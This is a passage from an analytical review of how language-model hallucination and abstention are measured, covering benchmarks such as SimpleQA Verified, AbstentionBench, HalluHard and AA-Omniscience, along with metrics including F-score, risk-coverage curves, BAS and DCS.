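Answering a question instead of abstaining raises a model's expected F-score whenever its probability $p$ of being right exceeds $F/2$, where $F$ is its current F-score. To maximise its score, Gemini 2.5 Pro should guess if it is more than 28% sure, and GPT-5 Nano, with an F-score of 14.4%, should guess if it is more than 7% sure. The F-score thus rewards guessing at lower confidence in weaker models. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a loophole of this kind and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers instead.

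Grading by F-score greatly lowers the scores of cautious models. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5%. They were right on almost the same share of their attempts, 55.9% and 54.1%, but Claude's F-score was 28.3%, about half of Gemini's.

### Questions that nobody should answer

AbstentionBench mixes ordinary questions with ones a model should not answer. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They made three more from maths and science problems by deleting the background needed to answer the final question. The benchmark has over 35,000 questions. Its main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

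Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set called MediQ. Model size made almost no difference, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar averages.

In the best-known result, Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. As Ravikumar also notes, this average comes from only two pairs of models. The study compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. In each pair, the reasoning model was made by further training the other model, which rules out many other explanations for the difference.

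Some of their other results support the same conclusion. In the Tulu 3 family, models abstained less after the stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Giving s1.1 more room to reason left its abstention unchanged on one set of maths problems and lowered it on another. But a similar test with OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The grader, a small language model, is another weak point. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, and the researchers checked it only on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which aren't reasoning models.

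Later studies suggest that the effect depends on the model. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more on a set of short questions when reasoning was switched on, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions and found that prompting them to reason step by step, with no change in training, improved abstention in most of them. The 24% figure comes from two open models from early 2025 and should not be read as a general effect of reasoning.

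The two models often expressed doubts in their reasoning that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but don't abstain. An evaluator who grades only the final answer will miss this. However, when Kirichenko and colleagues also gave the reasoning to their grader, it judged that models had abstained on more of the questions they should have answered.

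An easier way to make an unanswerable question is to take a multiple-choice test and delete the right option. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) did this with medical exams to make MedQAbstain, described in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*. They replaced the right answer with an "I abstain" option and described the choice as having clinical consequences. Leading models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question.

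When the correct option has been deleted, a model may choose a wrong one for at least two reasons. According to *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), it may not know the original answer, or it may know it and still fail to reject the remaining options. To separate these cases, the paper also reports abstention on only the questions that the model consistently got right before the deletion. Models may also have learned that tests nearly always include the right answer, and that guessing with little information often gains marks. On the reading test RACE, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right option 67% of the time without seeing the passage, according to *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026).

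If no question has a correct option, a model that always abstains gets a perfect score. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) avoids this by asking each of 194 science questions in two versions, one that includes the correct answer among the options and one that replaces it with another wrong answer. Abstaining on the first version counts as a mistake, and so does choosing any option on the second.

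The choice of wrong options also affects multiple-choice results. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested two models that answer questions about images. Both almost always rejected wrong options taken from unrelated subjects, but they did far worse when the wrong options were more plausible.

A test that uses only invented subjects can also make models look better at admitting ignorance than they are on real, obscure facts. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and some about real but obscure ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and give false answers about the real ones. The researchers suggest that models guess about real items because those items leave some trace in the training data. This fits the finding that a familiar name can switch off Claude's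 default of declining to answer.

### How choosing hard questions biases the test

Evaluators need questions that models get wrong, because a model that can answer every question correctly never needs to say "I don't know". Keeping only the questions that existing models fail distorts calibration, though it is the obvious way to find such questions.

Suppose a new model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. An older model fails 300 of the same questions. Because the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the new model gets only 150 of those 300 right. If the evaluator keeps only these 300 questions, the new model still has 80% confidence but only 50% accuracy. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, the new model averages 0.2 points per question on the full set and −1 point on the filtered set.

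SimpleQA used a milder filter, which kept a question if at least one of four replies was wrong. Wei and colleagues found that models consistently overstated their confidence on these questions, and the filter may explain part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. But it didn't make every measure of confidence unreliable, since how often o1-preview gave an answer over 100 attempts roughly matched its accuracy on the same questions.

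Filtering can also favour some models over others. Wei and colleagues found that questions that were hard for GPT-4 were also hard for Claude. Haas and colleagues then filtered the questions again, preferring those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed. Compared with the original test, the F-score fell by 3.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, 4.0 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, but rose by 2.9 for o4-mini. GPT-4o was used in the filtering, and the two Claude models are closely related to one that was. However, the new balance of topics may explain some of these changes, and the scores of newer Gemini models did not fall significantly, even though Gemini 2.0 Flash was also used in the filtering.

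It is common to keep only the questions that models find hard. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) does this too, although it starts from questions that reflect what many users want to know, which is an improvement. An evaluator can get difficult questions without this filter by choosing them for a feature of the subject, such as its popularity. Moon took 50 PopQA questions from each of ten levels of popularity. Questions about the most obscure subjects are hard for most models, but Moon did not use any model's mistakes to select them.

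### Wrong answer keys

Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished SimpleQA questions. After setting aside mistakes by the trainer and the automatic grader, they found faults in 2.8% of the questions and estimated an error rate of about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as those asking for a distance without specifying by road or by air. For others, reputable sources disagreed, for example on when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

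An error rate of 3% makes little difference to a model that guesses freely, but it can account for most of a careful model's recorded errors. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong on a test of 1,000 questions, spread evenly:

| | Answers given | Truly wrong | Right but marked wrong | Share of recorded errors due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 300 | 3 | about 9 | about 75% |
| Careless model | 1,000 | 400 | about 18 | about 4% |

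With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, the careful model should score 270 points but scores only about 181. Faulty keys also limit how strict a threshold the evaluator can use. If a share $e$ of the keys is wrong, even a model that answers every question correctly will have a measured accuracy of $1-e$, so it will score below the always-abstain baseline at any threshold above $1-e$. Ravikumar cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in 6.49% of questions on the exam benchmark MMLU. At that rate, a perfect model would score below that baseline at a threshold of 95%.

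As Ravikumar points out, under accuracy grading a model that notices a question is mislabelled and declines to answer gets no credit, while one that repeats the mistake in the answer key gets a full point.

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of wrong keys, because models appear to fail any question whose key is wrong. If 3% of the keys are wrong and models fail half of the sound questions, about 6% of the questions kept will have wrong keys. This may be one reason why Haas and colleagues found so many faults. They had repeatedly favoured hard questions before they checked for conflicting sources, and they then removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 12%. Their criteria were also different, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 3%.

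Some answer keys were correct but too exact. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The key was 8,282, and the original grader marked 8,333 as wrong. Haas and colleagues now accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Changes like this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score by 1.9 percentage points.

Forecasting questions would avoid several of these problems. If the question is what next month's inflation rate will be, no earlier model can have failed it, the answer can't be in the training data, and the official figure will later provide the correct answer. But the evaluator has to wait for that figure, and until it appears nobody knows the answer, so the test has to ask for probabilities instead of accepting "I don't know", as in weather forecasting. It also measures a different ability, because a model could forecast well and still not recognise which recorded facts it has failed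 to learn. Carelessly worded questions would still cause disputes.

### What counts as abstaining?

Few models answer with a plain "I don't know". Haas and colleagues ran the SimpleQA grader ten times on each reply and read the replies whose grades varied most. In one, a model asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department replied that he had been there for a very long time but that the show gave no exact number. In another, a model said it could find no footballer with the name in the question.

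Their revised instructions use the names of Barack Obama's children as an example. The table shows the grades they specify for several replies. The last column shows whether each reply would be an abstention under Kirichenko and colleagues' definition, which includes caveats and partial answers. This column is an interpretation of that definition, not the output of their grader.

| Reply | Grade in SimpleQA Verified | Abstention in AbstentionBench? |
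|---|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha, but the model isn't sure | Correct | Unclear |
| Malia | Incorrect | No |
| One is Malia, but the model isn't sure about the other | Not attempted | Yes |
| The model needs to know which Obama the user means | Not attempted | Yes |
| Perhaps James, but the user should check | Incorrect | Unclear |
| Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Not attempted | Probably |

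Under the rule behind the last row, a model must settle on one answer to be marked correct, so it can't get credit by listing several guesses that include the right one. The same instructions count "more than 50k" as not attempted when the answer is 120,000. Like "sometime in autumn" for a birthday, it gets no more credit than giving no answer.

A request for context is also graded "not attempted". That is reasonable for a question with one clear answer, but unfair for the question about the dog's medicine, where the best reply is to ask for her weight. Safety refusals get the same grade under these definitions because they neither contain the right answer nor contradict it. Ravikumar recommends scoring refusals on safety tests instead, and leaves open how to grade partial answers.

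Moon's experiments show how much the measured abstention rate depends on how replies are coded. He asked open models short factual questions under a stated scoring rule, and had a language model grade the replies with the SimpleQA instructions. The grader coded 12.7% of replies as abstentions stated in the first sentence, and another 7.7% as abstentions without such an opening statement. A grader that looks only for an opening "I don't know" would therefore miss nearly two in five abstentions. In three of the four model families, almost all abstentions lacked an opening statement.

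He then graded the replies again with a fixed rule that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure". Most of his main conclusions stayed the same, but two changed. One was the finding that models answered more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold. The difference was 6.2 percentage points with the language model as grader, but −3.2 points with the phrase rule.

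The other conclusion was about using P(IK), a model's own estimate of how likely it is to know the answer, to decide which questions it should decline. The phrase rule found so few abstentions that Moon could compare only four of his twelve model versions. Based on the language model's grades, those four gave up almost exactly as many right answers by abstaining as they would have by following P(IK), but based on the phrase rule, they gave up 17 more per 100 abstentions.

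The language model is the more credible of the two methods. On a random sample of 240 replies, it matched hand-checked labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the phrase rule. Moon advises evaluators to state how they code abstentions and to repeat important comparisons with a second method they have validated. It would also help to record separately whether a reply commits to an answer and whether it expresses doubt, since the three-way grade merges these.

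### Offering a way out

A model may abstain far more often if the prompt mentions abstaining. Moon put the same questions with and without a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". There was no penalty or threshold in either version. Average abstention rose from 4% to 54%, with large differences between models: OLMo 2 went from 1% to 81%, and Tulu 3 from 2% to 23%. The line also asks for a short reply, but a separate test suggests that brevity isn't the cause. When Moon added a request for brief replies to a prompt with a scoring rule, abstention fell from 20% to 9%. With no rule and only permission to say "I don't know", it was 55%, compared with 4% for the bare question. (How wording affects a model's response to a stated penalty is the subject of a later section.)

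In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that adding an explicit option to abstain on medical multiple-choice questions increased abstention far more than making the questions harder to answer. If offering the option has more effect than the difficulty of the question, an abstention rate from one format is weak evidence of how the model would behave in another.

In the study of image questions, adding "None of the above" to a bird-recognition test lowered one model's accuracy from 61.4% to 55.7%, even though the right answer was still among the choices.

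The label on the option also matters. "None of the above" means that all the other options are wrong, and a model needs some knowledge to say that. If the evaluator has deleted the right option, "None of the above" is the correct answer, while "I don't know" is honest but not correct. "I don't know" makes no claim about the options, and "I need assistance" asks for help. *CLEAR* compared all three and found that adding "I don't know" to a list that already included "None of the above" changed models' choices in ways it calls inconsistent and often illogical. A test should therefore use the label that matches what it is meant to measure.

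Results also vary with how a question is presented once its right answer is removed. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* deleted the right answers from multiple-choice questions and told eleven models that there might be no valid option. The models still chose an option on 12% to 97.5% of these questions, depending on the model. For every model, this share was between its results in two other formats.

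Evaluators don't have to decide what counts as an abstention if they ask for a confidence percentage. Wei and colleagues asked each model for its best guess and a percentage, so an evaluator can score the reply at any threshold. But this forces the model to guess instead of letting it choose whether to answer, and Ghosh and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence doesn't always match that choice. A single percentage is also hard to interpret when the question is faulty. If a model gives a speed for leopards with wings and adds "20%", the low percentage could reflect doubt about the speed or about whether such leopards exist.

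### Long answers

A short question has one answer to grade, but a page of legal or medical advice may contain dozens of claims. Suppose it has 20, each with a 95% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole page is right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Each claim needs its own confidence figure, because a reader who sees only "36%" for the whole page can't tell which claims to check.

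HalluHard measures errors at this level but does not elicit models' confidence. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. In each conversation, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims.

For the three non-programming subjects, the researchers used 100 conversations each and sampled up to five claims from every reply. A grader built on GPT-5 mini searches for the cited source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In programming, a single invented package or function makes the whole reply count as a hallucination. The table gives hallucination rates, with and without web search,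 for the two models that Fan and colleagues highlight.

| | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

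Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions and Claude's on programming rose slightly. Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at ensuring that sources supported the claims. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

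These figures are not comparable with error rates on SimpleQA, because HalluHard counts a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination and its average combines a share of claims with a share of whole replies. HalluHard's grading is also less certain. On about 120 claims from ten replies, the grader agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was sound, but only 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the reference supported the claim.

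HalluHard gives no credit for flagging a doubtful claim. A model that marked all its false claims as uncertain could have the same hallucination rate as a model that marked none. To reward these warnings, an evaluator could ask for a probability with each claim and average the Brier scores. But then a model could improve its average by adding easy claims it is sure of or leaving out difficult ones. Sampling a fixed number of claims per reply, as Fan and colleagues do, limits the advantage of writing less but doesn't show what the reply left out. An evaluator can calculate coverage for an open-ended reply only after listing the facts that a good answer should include.

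Claims in the same conversation also aren't independent. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies, and in subjects that require citations the hallucination rate tended to rise from turn to turn. An evaluator who treats 15 claims from one conversation as 15 separate tests will overstate how precise the result is.

An evaluator cannot reliably measure a model's confidence in a claim from a longer answer by turning that claim into a short question. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests 16 models on the same factual questions, asked on their own and as part of longer requests. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked directly but get it wrong in an account of his life. High confidence in the short answer would be justified,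 but it would mislead anyone who relied on the date in the longer text.

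## How do current models compare, and why do rankings disagree?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks language models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. It reports each model's accuracy, penalised score and hallucination rate. In November 2026, a different model led on each measure.

### AA-Omniscience and its first results

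*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or dropped ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers also filtered the questions using results from many companies' models to keep the set difficult, which can distort comparisons, as SimpleQA Verified showed. They acknowledge that the wording may favour GPT-5 and related models.

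The models have no search or other tools. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much a wrong answer costs. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies with each grade,

$$\text{index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

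The index is 100 times the average score with an error penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A partially correct answer, such as "25" for the coal coke question, scores 0.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, which is the score a model would get by never answering. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8.

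The hallucination rate excludes the questions that a model got right, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that the model was wrong on most questions. For example, a model with an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% did not correctly answer 43% of the questions. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those, which is 0.86 × 43 = 37% of all questions. Its index would be 57 − 37 = 20.

The table compares four models from the launch. Jackson and colleagues give the accuracy figures, three of the hallucination rates and the index for Claude 4.1 Opus. The other values are approximate because they were calculated using the formulas.

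| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Index (penalty of 1) | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 | −58 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | −50 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 tie for the highest accuracy, Claude 4.1 Opus has the best index, and Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate. GPT-5 comes last on both index and hallucination rate.

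The order also depends on the penalty. Grok 4 leads these four at penalties below roughly 0.4, Claude 4.1 Opus leads from there to about 2, and Haiku leads above that. But all four score below zero at penalties above about 1.2, so Haiku leads only where using none of them would be better. Jackson and colleagues call their penalty harsh and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point. Claude 4.1 Opus and Grok 4 would then nearly tie, at about 20 points each.

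Even with the penalty held fixed, no model led in every subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital choosing a model by the overall index would therefore have missed the one that led in health.

### The standings in November 2026

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy to separate the models, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave these leaders at the start of November:

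| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index (renamed "net score") | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 with less reasoning, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lowest first) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The highest index score has risen from 4.8 to 54 in a year, on a harder set of questions. Outscoring a model that never answers was difficult in 2025, but the leading models now do so easily.

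The formulas imply that Gemini 4 Carbon must have got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and about 22% wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. So per 100 questions, Fable gives nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. The two would tie if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.5. Someone who can easily check answers may reasonably prefer Fable, while Carbon is the better choice for someone who will act on them unchecked. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but an index no higher than Fable's, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

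Chance could easily explain the two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, since with 3,000 questions the standard error of the two Claude scores is about 1.5 points. Carbon's six-point lead is probably real. Contamination doesn't seem to be a large problem. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the published and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points.

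Developers' relative strengths have also changed. When the benchmark was launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. A year later, Anthropic's models lead on accuracy and Google's have the lowest hallucination rates. On SimpleQA Verified in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nearly every question, while Claude Opus 4 mostly abstained. Evidently, one model version's reputation for caution doesn't carry over to the next.

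### What a low hallucination rate can hide

A model can achieve a very low hallucination rate by hardly ever answering. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. This means it abstained or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it did not get right. That is good behaviour in a model that knows very little, but a low hallucination rate doesn't make it the most useful model on the list.

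The hallucination rate also covers a different set of questions for each model, because it includes only those the model failed to answer correctly. More accurate models have fewer such questions, and these tend to be the hardest. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. A weaker model gets 400 right, abstains on 400 about unfamiliar subjects, and gets 200 wrong because a familiar name misleads it. Its hallucination rate is 200/600, or 33%. A stronger model gets the same 400 right, correctly answers 300 of the questions the weaker one abstained on, and responds in the same way to the rest. It makes the same 200 errors but fails to answer only 300 questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is 200/300, or 67%.

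The stronger model is better for every user, yet its rate is twice as high. If it had learned the 200 misleading answers instead, its rate would have dropped to zero, so the distortion can go either way. An evaluator can correct for this by comparing the models only on the 300 questions that neither got right, where both have a rate of 67%. Ravikumar notes that neither AA-Omniscience nor the three similar efforts he reviews separates its results by capability.

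The choice of denominator alone doesn't explain Claude Fable 5.1's high rate. The model also gave more than four times as many wrong answers in total as Gemini 4 Carbon on the same 3,000 questions.

The distortion does affect a more widely quoted ranking, though. Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into an overall Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model with Fable's figures (68% right, 22% wrong and 10% abstained) earns 8.36 of the 15 available points. If it replaced a tenth of its abstentions with right answers and changed nothing else, it would earn 8.35. The loss is tiny, but a right answer should never lower a score. The net score avoids this problem because a right answer always adds a point.

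The Intelligence Index also includes HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis scores it only on correct answers, leaving out the calibration error measured in the original. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10% in the index, twice that of the hallucination rate.

### With and without search

AA-Omniscience tests recall, because the models can't look anything up. But many people use models that can search the web, and gaps in such a model's memory matter less than whether it searches and reads the results correctly. In HalluHard, search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate but cut GPT-5.2's by much less, which reversed their ranking.

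Jackson and colleagues argue that recall still matters, because a model that doesn't recognise an acronym will search for the wrong thing. They also suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know less but abstain more, suit systems with tools, since admitting ignorance can prompt a search. Both points are plausible, but their experiment doesn't test either, since none of the models had tools. Rankings of models tested without search are also a poor guide to how products with search will perform.

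### Risk-coverage curves

A test that lets the model decide when to answer shows only one of the model's possible trade-offs between answering more questions and making fewer errors. On AA-Omniscience, leaving partial answers aside, Grok 4 answered about 78% of the questions and got half of those wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered about 38% and got 58% of those wrong. Haiku looks more careful and has a far lower hallucination rate, even though a larger share of its answers were wrong.

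Suppose we deleted half of Grok 4's answers at random. It would then have about 19% of all questions right and 19% wrong, compared with Haiku's 16% right and 22% wrong. Grok 4's hallucination rate would fall to about 23%, below Haiku's 26%. Random deletion involves no self-knowledge, so Haiku's low rate is no evidence that it recognises its own gaps better than Grok 4 does. Haiku may still choose sensibly which questions to answer, but we can't tell from these figures.

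To compare models fairly, an evaluator needs the error rate at every level of coverage. A risk-coverage curve provides this. The evaluator gets an answer and a confidence value for every question, and sorts the answers from most to least confident. For the $k$ most confident answers out of $N$,

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{k}{N},\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{\text{errors among the }k\text{ answers}}{k}$$

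Plotting risk against coverage for every $k$ gives the curve. If the confidence values are useful, risk is low on the left, where the model gives only its most confident answers, and rises to the overall error rate on the right.

Models A and B from the earlier example both got 60 of 100 questions right, but their curves differ. Model A gave every answer the same confidence, so its expected risk is 40% at any coverage. Model B was more confident in each of its right answers than in any of its wrong ones, so its risk stays at zero up to 60% coverage, then rises to 25% at 80% coverage and 40% at full coverage.

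The area under the curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Model A has an AURC of 0.40 and Model B about 0.09. But AURC depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the confidence signal, because a random ordering gives an area equal to the overall error rate. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o had an AURC of 0.05 on the medical exam MedQA, where its error rate was 9%, and 0.76 on SimpleQA, where its error rate was 79%. So sorting by confidence helped noticeably on MedQA and hardly at all on SimpleQA, which the two AURCs alone wouldn't show. Like AUROC, AURC uses the order of the confidence values but not their size.

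### The Behavioral Alignment Score

The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which Wu and colleagues derived by averaging over all thresholds, does take account of size. Its maximum is 1, and confident errors can push it far below zero. They applied it to twelve models on SimpleQA, MedQA and problems from the AIME mathematics competition, asking each model to state its confidence along with its answer. The table gives the scores of five of the models on SimpleQA.

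| | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 32.9% | 60.1% | 0.65 | −0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 52.7% | 0.60 | −0.48 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 68.8% | 0.74 | −1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 68.1% | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% | 58.5% | 0.77 | −0.66 |

Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium are almost identical on the first three measures, but Llama's BAS is much worse. Both models were often overconfident, though Llama gave many more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%, where the penalty rises steeply. Of the five models, GPT-oss-120b got the fewest questions right but has the second-best BAS.

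All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA and above zero on MedQA, so the choice of questions made a bigger difference than the choice of model. On AIME, Grok-3 Mini had the highest accuracy and GPT-oss-120b the highest BAS, but the margins of error are too wide to say which of the two has the better BAS.

The way the evaluator asks for confidence matters about as much. Wu and colleagues repeated the SimpleQA test with five models. They asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and kept the most likely one. Llama's BAS rose from −2.97 to −0.25, almost level with the leader, GPT-oss-120b, at −0.22. Accuracy and AURC barely changed. Changing the prompt can therefore change how models rank by BAS.

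Recalibration had an even larger effect. Wu and colleagues used a separate set of questions to learn how often each model was right at each level of stated confidence, and replaced the stated values accordingly. This raised Llama's BAS to 0.02. They present this as a substantial improvement, and it does remove the harmful overconfidence. But the recalibrated values were hardly more informative than a single average. A model that is right 19.4% of the time and states 19.4% confidence in every answer would also score 0.02. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, it would score 0.19.

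In practice, BAS may add little to the logarithmic score. Wu and colleagues found that the two are highly correlated because confident errors dominate both. BAS does have the advantage of a natural zero, with a negative value meaning that a user with no particular attitude to risk would have done better to ignore the model.

### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that all of these scores depend only on the answer the model chose. In his example, two models each put 40% probability on the right option of a multiple-choice question. One spreads 59% over the wrong options and puts 1% on "I don't know". The other spreads 21% over the wrong options and puts 39% on "I don't know". Both models choose the right answer, so a test that penalises errors would give both full marks.

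Burns's Distributional Correctness Score, or DCS, separates them. If $p_c$ is the probability on the right option, $P_W$ the total on the wrong ones and $p_{\text{idk}}$ the probability on "I don't know", then in its standard form

$$\mathrm{DCS}=(p_c-P_W)(1-p_{\text{idk}})$$

The model that leans towards wrong options scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19, and the one that leans towards abstaining scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. A model scores 1 if it is completely confident in the right answer, −1 if it is completely confident in wrong ones, and 0 if it puts all its confidence in "I don't know". The evaluator can also weight right and wrong options differently to set a threshold other than 50%.

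DCS is deliberately not a proper scoring rule. Burns argues that a factual question has one fixed answer, so it makes no sense to ask a model for frequencies, and that the aim should be trustworthy behaviour. But a model's answers do have frequencies across many questions, and those are what calibration concerns. The design also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a model's best answer has probability $b$ of being right, and it puts $d$ on "I don't know" and the rest on that answer. Its expected score is

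$$(1-d)^2(2b-1)$$

If $b$ is above 50%, the model does best with $d=0$, which means claiming complete certainty. If $b$ is below 50%, it does best by putting everything on "I don't know". For example, if the model believes two options are 60% and 40% likely, reporting those probabilities has an expected score of 0.04, while claiming 100% for the likelier option has an expected score of 0.20. DCS is intended to capture a model's full range of beliefs, but it rewards the model for misreporting them. A model trained to maximise DCS would act the same way as it would under a simple penalty of 1.

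This objection is weaker when DCS is used to describe models that nobody has trained on it. Burns used it to score six open models, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, on twelve existing multiple-choice benchmarks with "I don't know" added as an option. On six of the benchmarks, every model's average score was negative. The highest average was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%.

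Burns interprets the negative scores as a sign of overconfidence, but they depend heavily on the number of options. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options and "I don't know" scores (0.2 − 0.6) × 0.8 = −0.32, even though it favours no answer. With two options, an even spread scores zero. The weakest model, DialoGPT-Medium, averaged −0.34 on the four-option MMLU and about zero on PIQA, which has two options. A model with no knowledge and no confidence would score roughly the same, so a negative DCS is not by itself evidence of hallucination. The score also requires the probability of every option, so it can't be used for the many commercial models that don't reveal these probabilities.

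### Asking chatbots the same questions every day

All of the comparisons so far use questions with one short, fixed answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun testing chatbots on the kind of question citizens ask. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first of a planned series of reports in 2026, describes how its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff marked the replies by hand for accuracy, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility and "transparency", which includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits.

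Many of the replies were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive questions. The recurring faults were mostly missing warnings. Chatbots gave old figures and policies as current, and several gave one answer as if it applied everywhere when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A grader with a single answer key might well mark such a reply correct, even though it would mislead readers who live where a different rule applies.

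Asking the same question every day can reveal answers that change, such as the three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for one birthday. AA-Omniscience can't reveal this because each model answers each question only once. Over ten weeks, though, an answer may also change because the company has updated the chatbot or the facts have changed, so inconsistency isn't always a sign of guessing.

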